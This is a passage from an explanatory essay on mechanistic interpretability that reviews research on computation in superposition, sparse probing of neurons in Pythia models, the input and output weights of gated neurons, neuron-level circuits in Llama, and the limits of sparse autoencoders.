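| "Michael", "Jordan" and one other | 1.05 |
| "Michael" and two others | 0.10 |
| Three others | 0.007 |

The second reading has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it rarely comes near a threshold of 0.5.

A smaller p reduces the number of wrong neurons but also leaves fewer neurons to average. Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√n, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ neurons and makes the error fall roughly as 1/√n. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the number of neurons then has to grow only as (log m)⁸, but Shi and colleagues point out that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The theorem guarantees a small error for every permitted input, so we can infer little from it about how well a layer of realistic size would do on typical inputs.

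So far, every input has had its own coordinate. In a language model the inputs would already be in superposition, so each neuron would read them through probes with interference. Hänni and colleagues prove that about √m neurons are enough in that case, apart from logarithmic factors. Errors would still build up from layer to layer, so their construction adds layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. The resulting deep network can imitate a sparse logical circuit with m values per layer, using about m^⅔ neurons per layer, for nearly all permitted inputs.

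In these constructions, no single neuron represents "Michael Jordan". A neuron's input weights are still a linear probe, but the probe measures how many of about 50 unrelated features are present. The neuron responds to any of the 1,225 pairs of these features, so someone who studied the texts that activate it would find no common theme. The new feature appears only in a second weighted sum, over many neurons. The output weights can compute this sum by having each of the 25 neurons add a small multiple of the representation vector for "Michael Jordan" to the residual stream. The next layer can then read the new feature from the residual stream as it would a stored feature.

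### Storing outputs and computing them

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions if few are active at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that the number of features a layer can compute grows much more slowly.

They consider a network that has to be able to compute any list of M ANDs, depending only on how one sets its weights. Even with the same pairs, there are M! possible orders of the list, and each order requires different weights. Since B bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ cases, the weights must contain at least

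log₂(M!) ≈ M log₂ M

bits for nearly all lists. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, n must be at least on the order of √(M log M). Conversely, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The argument only counts bits, so it holds for any nonlinearity, and a similar bound applies if the network may give wrong answers for a fixed share of the relevant inputs below one half.

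The table compares storing features with computing them when two inputs are active, so at most one AND is true. The middle column uses the random-vector construction from the section on capacity, with an error below 0.5. The last column assumes a single square matrix of 8-bit weights.

| ANDs | Dimensions sufficient to store them | Neurons necessary to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 227 | 1,520 |
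| 1 billion | 337 | 59,600 |

Storing a thousand times as many outputs requires only about 1.5 times as many dimensions, but computing them requires 39 times as many neurons. The limit is still high for layers of ordinary size. With n = 16,384 neurons, it is n²/log₂ n, or about 19 million outputs, up to a constant factor.

This bound applies to a network that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a single task can require far fewer neurons. The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow because their network always computes the same set of all pairs. The averaging weights pick out a particular pair, and the neuron count does not include them.

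Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with about √M log M neurons. In Hänni and colleagues' network, each input has its own random set of neurons, and the neurons shared by two inputs' sets compute the output for that pair. Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own set and connect both of its inputs to that set. This works well for inputs that appear in few outputs, but the older method is better for inputs that appear in many, so Adler and Shavit combine the two. When k inputs are active, the number of neurons in their construction grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ alone exceeds 10¹⁶ for k = 50. If tens or hundreds of features are active at a typical token, language models must either compute in some other way or accept errors.

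### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example of training finding such a solution. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(z) for each of 100 rarely active features with values between −1 and 1. Without sharing neurons between features, the network could get 50 features right and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of ⅙ when it is active, so this naive solution has an average error of 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

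Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, offer another explanation. The network stored its features along random, slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, where the network read each feature along its own representation vector. These readings contained interference from the other features, and the neurons had to correct for it. Their actual task was therefore to produce

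ReLU(z) + Mz

where z is the list of feature values and the matrix M consists of the corrections. The second term is linear in the features, so a good score on the combined task does not show that the neurons computed 100 nonlinear functions.

The deciding test is to set M to zero. A network that computes in superposition should still beat the naive solution, but the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training without it, so M was not just helping training find a solution that didn't need M. Up to a certain size, a larger M gave a larger advantage. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network. A solution they built by hand from M alone beat the naive one, but by less than the trained network did. Still, the loss of the advantage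 without M is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation that the network computes in superposition.

In the follow-up *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a network of the same size to share its neurons after all. (Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection, which eliminated M, and replaced the squared error with its fourth power. One error of 1 adds 1 to the loss under both measures. Ten errors of 0.4 add 1.6 under squared error but only 0.26 under the fourth power, which makes many small errors preferable to one large one. The network again computed half of the features and ignored the rest when trained with squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power. So did networks trained with every other exponent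 above 2 that they tried.

The learned solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. Replacing all the weights with a simple pattern that has three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only 13%, whereas the naive solution's loss was 28 times as high. Because features share neurons, the network's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, but the smaller outputs reduce interference with inactive features.

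Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks that they trained. With squared error, the average squared interference in a linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, and with fourth-power error it was almost exactly at the minimum. But sharing still occurred when Elhage and colleagues used squared error to train a network to compute absolute values. This may be because their network ended in a ReLU that removed negative interference, while the compressed network had no such filter.

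### Do language models compute this way?

Language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of the next token, not to minimize either of these losses, and I know of no result that shows which solution this favours. Other small networks do learn to share neurons for computation. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found that networks trained on pairwise ANDs use the method with one set of neurons per output. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) describes a small network that assigns each token a sparse set of neurons and reads its outputs linearly from them.

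But a network that handles many facts with few neurons is not necessarily computing in superposition. In a six-neuron network trained on the athlete example, some neurons worked as planned, while others used subtraction. For example, if "Babe" counts as 1, "Ruth" as −1, "Peyton" as 2 and "Manning" as −2, the two parts of a real name add up to zero, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. Two neurons can detect any nonzero sum, however many names there are. Their outputs don't identify which athlete the text mentions, but the task didn't require that.

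A successful probe is weak evidence too, because layers with random weights also compute ANDs. Suppose every input weight is randomly 1 or −1 and there are no biases. If both names are present, neurons whose two weights have the same sign receive 2 or −2 and output 1 on average, while neurons whose weights have opposite signs output 0. If only one name is present, both groups output 0.5 on average. Subtracting the second group's average from the first's gives 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed weights. They suggest this could explain why probes on language models can detect arbitrary combinations of features, including ones the model may never use.

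There is little direct evidence from language models. Hänni and colleagues cite the finding that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small hardly affect its output, as one would expect if later layers corrected small errors, but they call this weak evidence. They also mention two-word combinations that are represented on small groups of neurons but not on any single neuron (the next section covers such neurons for compound words). Their own constructions would spread each feature over many more neurons.

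*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) tested how much a language model uses such logic. Some units in the 125-million-parameter model could compute only "A and B" or "A and not B", with A and B between 0 and 1. During training, genuine combinations of two features survived mainly in the first layer, while units elsewhere drifted towards using one value to scale the other. When Oskin added units that track whether a feature occurred earlier in the text, the logical structure lasted and spread to deeper layers. The model may therefore have had less use for combining features at a single position than across positions, though a standard feed-forward layer could behave differently.

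## What do neurons in trained language models read and write?

If a neuron is a thresholded probe for one feature, its activation alone should be enough to determine whether that feature is present. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so they used probes to find the relevant ones.

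### Probes restricted to a few neurons

An ordinary probe on the hidden activations of a feed-forward layer gives a weight to every neuron. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, and with k = 1 it is a threshold on one neuron's activation. These probes read the activations of neurons, and the neurons read the residual stream.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer with 16,384 neurons contains 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an optimization algorithm to find the provably best group among these. For larger k, they fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated this until k neurons were left.

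They scored the probes by precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). A neuron with high recall but low precision responds to something broader than the feature, or to several features. For example, a neuron in Pythia 6.9B is active on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns, a set that no ordinary grammatical term covers.

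A neuron can also score highly because of the texts chosen for the test. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but titles caused fewer than half of its activations. Most of its other activations came from section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of text to lower the score.

### Neurons for French and for Go code

The best candidates for one-feature neurons respond to properties of a whole passage, such as its language, and lie mostly in the middle layers. One neuron is active on French text and almost nowhere else. Another is active on code in the programming language Go. It responds to the keyword "return" only in Go, although many other programming languages have the same keyword.

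To find out whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron's activation at zero and measured how much the model's loss increased. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

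An 8% increase is large for one neuron in 12,000, and it shows that the small model depends on this neuron when it processes French. The 0.2% is harder to interpret because the large model may have many neurons that carry the same information, or it may depend less on this information. Because the neuron is normally inactive outside French, an activation of zero also means "not French". The experiment therefore measures the effect of one wrong reading while other evidence about the language is still available elsewhere in the model.

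This experiment also cannot show that the neuron responds only to French. It responds to French names in English text too, and many of the neurons for code stop activating inside comments. A second feature that occurs once in a million tokens would barely affect any average. Gurnee and colleagues consider these neurons monosemantic but accept that proving it is extremely difficult.

### Compound words

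In the early layers, single neurons are much less specific. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many individual neurons almost perfectly distinguished a compound word from phrases that share only one of its words, but on ordinary text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those 20 texts would have concluded that the neuron detects German.

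Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. In Pythia 1B, three neurons in the same layer each respond to "social security" and many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" from nearly everything else. To see why, suppose there are a million other phrases, and each neuron responds equally strongly to "social security" and a random thousand of the others. About three of the other phrases would then activate two of the neurons, and the chance that even one of them would activate all three is one in a thousand.

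Compound words suit this arrangement because only one of them can end at a given token. This avoids the errors the neuron made in the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, when two features were present at once. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons also tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as we would expect if a single partial match should not activate them.

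Gurnee and colleagues call this superposition. They argue that models learn more phrases and names than they have neurons, which is plausible, but they did not count the phrases and names. A feature that takes several neurons to detect could instead be composed of simpler features. A model might detect athletes with one neuron for each sport, or living female footballers with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football". The athlete case is easy to recognize, because usually only one of the neurons is active for each person. The footballer case is harder, because all three neurons are active together, as the neurons for "social security" are.

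### Larger models

Larger models concentrate a feature in fewer neurons on average, but this varies by feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as the models grew. Features for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some very simple features, such as capitalization, were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing processes. A larger model can have a dedicated neuron for a feature that a small model lacks the capacity to represent separately. It can also split a feature among several neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphatic text online. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then perform worse on the large model, even though that model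 represents them in more detail. All seven models come from one family and share the same training data, so other families may differ.

### What a neuron adds to what it reads

Probing covers only the input side of a neuron. One can also compare its input weights with its output weights, without running the model on any text. The neuron strengthens what it detects if the two point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions.

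A gated neuron with gate weights p, linear weights q and output weights v adds Swish(p · x) × (q · x) × v to the stream. If we ignore normalization, this changes the reading along q from q · x to

(q · x) × (1 + Swish(p · x) × (q · v))

Suppose p · x = 3, so that Swish(p · x) is about 2.86. The neuron then multiplies the reading by 1.29 if q · v is 0.1, and by 0.71 if q · v is −0.1. The factor is the same for positive and negative readings, so a neuron with positive q · v strengthens evidence against a feature as well as evidence for it.

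Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models by the cosines between these vectors, treating cosines between −0.5 and 0.5 as close to zero. Only the absolute value of the cosine between p and v matters, because reversing both q and v leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

| | v unlike p | v similar or opposite to p |
|---|---|---|
| v similar to q | Conditional enrichment | Enrichment |
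| v opposite to q | Conditional depletion | Depletion |
| v unlike q | Orthogonal output | Proportional change |

In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of neurons fall outside the "orthogonal output" class, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do. More than 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment. Chance can't explain this, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.016. In all 12 models, the median cosine between q and v is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, where depletion neurons appear.

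Enrichment neurons usually write partly in directions they don't read. If the cosine between q and v is 0.5, 25% of v's squared length lies along q, and at 0.8, near the highest values that commonly occur, 64% does. The rest is orthogonal to q. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons add related facts, such as the direction for Dublin when they detect Ireland, and that late depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested either idea by removing the neurons.

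Gerstner and Schütze's case studies come from the last layers of OLMo 7B. One enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the stream already favours that word, for example after the description of an e-book. One conditional depletion neuron promotes "these" when the stream favours "today" or "nowadays" but not yet "these", as in texts where "these days" would fit. They chose neurons with unusually clear effects on the output, so most neurons are probably harder to describe.

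Neurons that weaken what they read also tend to have open gates more often than those that strengthen it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports a strong negative correlation between the cosine of q and v and the share of tokens on which p · x is positive. A count of neurons therefore probably understates how much weakening takes place on a typical text.

### The opposite pattern without gates

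Models with ordinary GELU neurons show nearly the reverse pattern. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, trained such models with 29 to 405 million parameters. For each neuron, they calculated the direction in the stream that would raise its activation most, averaged it over many texts and took the dot product of that average with the neuron's output weights. In the largest models, the product was negative for 83% of neurons, compared with half before training, so most neurons write against the direction that activates them.

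In their smaller models, almost all neurons in the layers before the middle did this, while between a quarter and a half of those in the second half strengthened what they read. Gerstner and Schütze also note that depletion neurons in GPT-2, which uses GELU, occur mostly in earlier layers. So the claim that early layers enrich and late layers deplete holds only for gated models.

Training creates this relation between input and output weights. Oh and colleagues paused training, swapped the output weights among the neurons in each layer, and resumed. Each neuron's output weights partly turned back towards their direction before the swap, while its input weights barely moved. If the swap came early enough, the loss recovered fully even though the old pairing had only partly returned, so more than one pairing works equally well. When they trained models on text with shuffled tokens, the strongest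 pairs no longer pointed in opposite directions.

Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces neurons that oppose their own input. Elhage and colleagues suggested in their 2021 paper on transformer circuits that such neurons may delete information under certain conditions. For instance, a neuron could replace a feature with a more specific one once there is enough evidence.

Most of these neurons also have little direct effect on the predicted token. Oh and colleagues found that only about one in twelve changed the logits by more than their chosen threshold, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten acted mainly through later layers, whose neurons read their outputs. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes therefore describes only a minority of neurons well.

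### Several concepts in one set of weights

For that minority, the list can be very clear. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. Both kinds affect a few tokens much more than the rest, so each neuron's effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis.

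Kurtosis can also indicate whether a weight vector mixes several concepts. Suppose a vector gives 100,000 tokens bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1, but raises the scores of 100 related tokens by 10. The excess kurtosis of the scores is then 8.2. If the vector instead raises the scores of four unrelated groups of 100 tokens by 5, the variance is the same, but the excess kurtosis is only 2.0.

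Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use this to take neurons apart. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a vector r of the same length that minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of r's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, r)

The first term favours vectors that affect few tokens, the second favours vectors close to w, and λ sets the balance. ROTATE obtains r by reflecting w, which preserves its length but can point it in any direction, so only the cosine term keeps r close to w. After finding one vector, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, the search ignores the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again. It does this 50 times for each weight vector and needs no text.

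If w is approximately a sum of channels, then

w · x ≈ r₁ · x + r₂ · x + …

and a strong reading on any one channel can activate the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on the gate weights of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that matched the description and texts that did not. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly for 46 to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. For directions from sparse autoencoders the figure was 33 to 49%, and for a random baseline 17 to 25%.

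They also removed one channel r at a time from the gate weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that best matched the removed channel, and barely changed on texts that best matched a different one. Part of this contrast follows from how they assigned the texts, because removing r lowers the reading most where r · x is large. But the small effect on the other texts means that different channels account for different activations.

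The 50 channels together reproduce w with a cosine above 0.95, but this is weaker evidence. Fifty otherwise unrelated directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 to w, would add up to a vector with a cosine of 0.97 to w. The channels show that one neuron's weights mix several concepts, but the weights may be divisible in other ways. ROTATE finds only concepts that show in individual tokens, and it works best in the middle and late layers.

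The channels help to describe neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues merged the channel descriptions for each of 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a text activated the neuron. Their descriptions won two to three times as often as those of the competing methods. Against a method based on the texts that activate a neuron most, they did best on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, winning 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, they roughly tied with a method that combined a neuron's top-activating texts with token scores.

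### Strong and weak activations

The probe account predicts that weaker activations often have causes other than the feature the neuron detects. The table illustrates this for the earlier neuron, with 4,096 dimensions, 399 other active features and a threshold of 0.8. It shows how often the neuron's reading falls in each of two ranges, per million token positions.

| Reading | Target present | Target absent |
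|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | 22 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | 274 | 5,200 |

The target feature is present in 97% of the strongest activations but only 5% of the moderate ones. A researcher who looked only at the 20 texts that activate the neuron most strongly would think it responds to a single feature, although interference causes most of its activations.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the weaker activations matter, though in image classifiers. They removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed for every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. These totals include harmful effects as well as helpful ones, so some of the effect of weak activations may be interference that doesn't help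 the network.

Other weak activations follow a clear pattern. One neuron responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on the images that activate it most leaves out the dog-like animals. Another responds to birds at every activation level, but to different kinds of birds at different levels.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

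activation ≈ u₁ × P(snow) + u₂ × P(dog) + …

where P is the probability that the concept appears in the image and the weights u are fitted to the neuron's activations. This reverses ordinary probing, which predicts a concept from neurons. It also resembles the formula for a neuron that reads a sum of features, with u in the role of w · a, the neuron's response to a feature's representation vector.

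Oikarinen and Weng's predictions, which used at most ten concepts per neuron, had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, twice that of the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only 14% of the variance. Replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones closed only 7% of the gap between using the neuron's average and a perfect prediction. Perhaps the list of concepts lacked the ones the network uses, or each neuron responds weakly to far more than ten. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation.

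### Which neurons fit the probe account?

The French and Go neurons come closest to thresholded probes for one feature, at least on common texts. The neurons for compound words, the neurons with several vocabulary channels, and the image neuron for snow and dogs fit a probe that mixes several features. This second group is probably larger. Sparse probing can't show how large it is, because it selects the best neuron for a given feature, but Avrahamy and colleagues decomposed a random sample of neurons.

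Neurons that respond periodically to numbers fit neither description if every feature must be a single direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found the number helix, also found such neurons in GPT-J. These neurons fit the probe account if a feature may occupy a circle, because a neuron can then respond to one arc of the circle, as with the days of the week. For example, a neuron whose input weights point towards the last digit 7 might be active only for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Such a neuron is still a thresholded linear probe, but it detects only part of the last-digit feature.

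A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B is a more serious exception. Its input vectors, p and q, both point away from the direction for "again", and its output weights point towards it. On 68% of tokens, p · x is positive and q · x is negative, so the neuron subtracts the "again" direction from the stream. In the strongest of these cases, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When "again" is a likely next word, as after "once", both dot products are negative. Swish(p · x) is then a small negative number, its product with q · x is positive, and the neuron adds a little of the "again" direction.

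These last activations are the easiest to interpret, but they never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's other activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, so a search for its strongest activations would miss them. They also occur when the gate's reading is below zero, where a thresholded probe would output zero. Describing this neuron requires the signs of both readings and the direction of the output weights, as well as the features it reads.

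## What can be concluded from an individual neuron?

One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A label of "Korean", based on a few examples, would miss the other three. Because of cases like this, many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. Recent results on both neurons and these directions make the case for switching look less clear.

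### The case against neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 512 hidden neurons in a one-layer transformer. They most closely studied an autoencoder with 4,096 directions. One direction responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. Looking at individual neurons would barely reveal this. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among its 20 strongest activations, and it had a single example. The neuron that correlates most with the Arabic direction responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

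One of the researchers then rated 162 neurons and directions without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median score was 12 for directions and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap was smaller in an automated test. A language model read a description of each neuron or direction and guessed which tokens it promotes. Its guesses were 74% accurate for directions and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

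Training can favour mixed neurons even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one of them is present at a time, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. They also trained models with so few active neurons that superposition could not occur, and the neurons still mixed features.

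### Does only the layer's output matter?

A more radical objection is that neuron activations are an implementation detail. A feed-forward layer affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. Suppose two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂ have the same output weights v. Together they add (h₁ + h₂)v to the residual stream, so activations of 3 and 1 have the same effect on later layers as activations of 2 and 2. On this view, researchers should decompose the layer's output and ignore its neurons.

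The objection is correct about what later layers can use, but the output alone does not show how the layer produced it. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so to predict the layer's response to an unfamiliar text, we need to know which neurons will become active. The output also has no natural units, since its coordinates are the arbitrary axes of the residual stream.

### Circuits made of neurons

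Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice of units matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for one behaviour of a model. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

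Let m be the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The method estimates a unit's contribution to m by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two sentences of a pair by the gradient of m with respect to the activation. It computes this gradient after replacing each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given text. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. The method therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication.

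They kept the units with the largest contributions, fixed all others at their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m_none is the value of m when every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. They also fixed only the circuit's units at their averages, which should remove the preference.

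Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from coordinates of the layer's output. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, but about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Circuits of sparse autoencoder directions were no smaller than the neuron circuits. The autoencoders had kept a modest advantage under an older method of estimating contributions, so part of that advantage came from the method. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons again did far better than output coordinates and about as well as autoencoders.

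The factor of 100 is less surprising given how a neuron writes to the stream. It adds a multiple of its output weights, which usually have nonzero entries in every coordinate. If these weights point in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, capturing 90% of their squared length takes about 1,800 coordinates. Earlier circuit studies that used output coordinates as "neurons" had therefore compared autoencoders with arbitrary axes. Bricken and colleagues examined hidden neurons, so this criticism does not apply to their ratings.

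Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

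One neuron in the group for capitals had a large effect by itself. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

### What a small circuit leaves open

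A neuron can have a clear role in a circuit and still have several meanings. The agreement test contains only a few kinds of sentences, none with chess notation, so a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and chess notation would work as well there as one that responds only to plural nouns. Fixing the other neurons at their averages also preserves whatever they contribute equally to all the test sentences. The 200 neurons therefore account for the difference between singular and plural, but they could not process the sentences alone.

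Some neurons in the agreement circuit have mixed responses. One in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates positively at the end of pairs of English names, such as "Bagby and Nimer", and negatively on plural forms in other languages. Both signs matter in a gated neuron, so a label based on the positive activations describes only part of what the neuron does.

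A neuron's label can also omit its role in a task. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on a digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by AUROC, which here is the probability that the neuron contributes more to a random problem whose sum has that digit than to a random problem whose sum doesn't. The table shows three of these neurons.

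| Automatic description, shortened | Digit of the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The word "and" before lists | Ends in 1 | 0.999 |
| Years ending in 7, in texts about US presidents | Ends in 7 | 0.990 |
| History, especially Lyndon B. Johnson | Tens digit is 6 | 0.882 |

The descriptions came from ordinary text, where additions are rare, so they may be accurate for most of the neurons' activations. Someone who relied on them would still not guess that the model uses these neurons for arithmetic, although the second description contains a clue. That neuron is active on the token "201" when "7" follows, so it may help predict a final 7 in both years and sums.

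The two groups' results are compatible because Bricken and colleagues asked whether a person can explain a neuron's activations across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons one behaviour requires. Their models also differ in size and design, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons may let a layer hold more features without larger circuits. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and were uninformative about the task.

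### Are learned features better units?

Sparse autoencoders produce units that are easier to label, but they only approximate the model. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 directions preserved 94.5%. These percentages can make the approximation look better than it is, because 0% corresponds to deleting the whole layer. If deleting a layer raised the loss by 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), preserving 94.5% would still leave the loss 0.11 nats higher, and the model would give the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.

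Bushnaq reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may reduce performance further. A circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error, since the neurons are parts of the model itself.

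The number of learned features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. Base64 encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature among 512 learned features, three among 4,096 and more among 16,384, an effect called feature splitting. Of the three, one responds mainly to letters, one to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits is useful to the model because the tokenizer merges two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single digit. But it is hard to say whether the model has one base64 feature, three or many.

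In feature absorption, a general direction stays inactive in some cases because a more specific one is active instead. Something similar happens with the Arabic direction. In the examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic direction was active on exactly those five. A researcher who monitored only the general direction would conclude that these tokens were not Arabic. Training an autoencoder encourages this pattern because a single direction that combines Arabic and the prefix keeps fewer directions active than a separate direction for each. Autoencoders also tend to break up features that lie on curves, as described earlier.

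Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover known directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

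This is a hard test. With 19 other features active, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.44 when the feature values are near 1, compared with 0.31 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 399 other features. But difficulty alone does not explain the failure, because when all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of the directions while the other three recovered almost none. Those three still explained about 67% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

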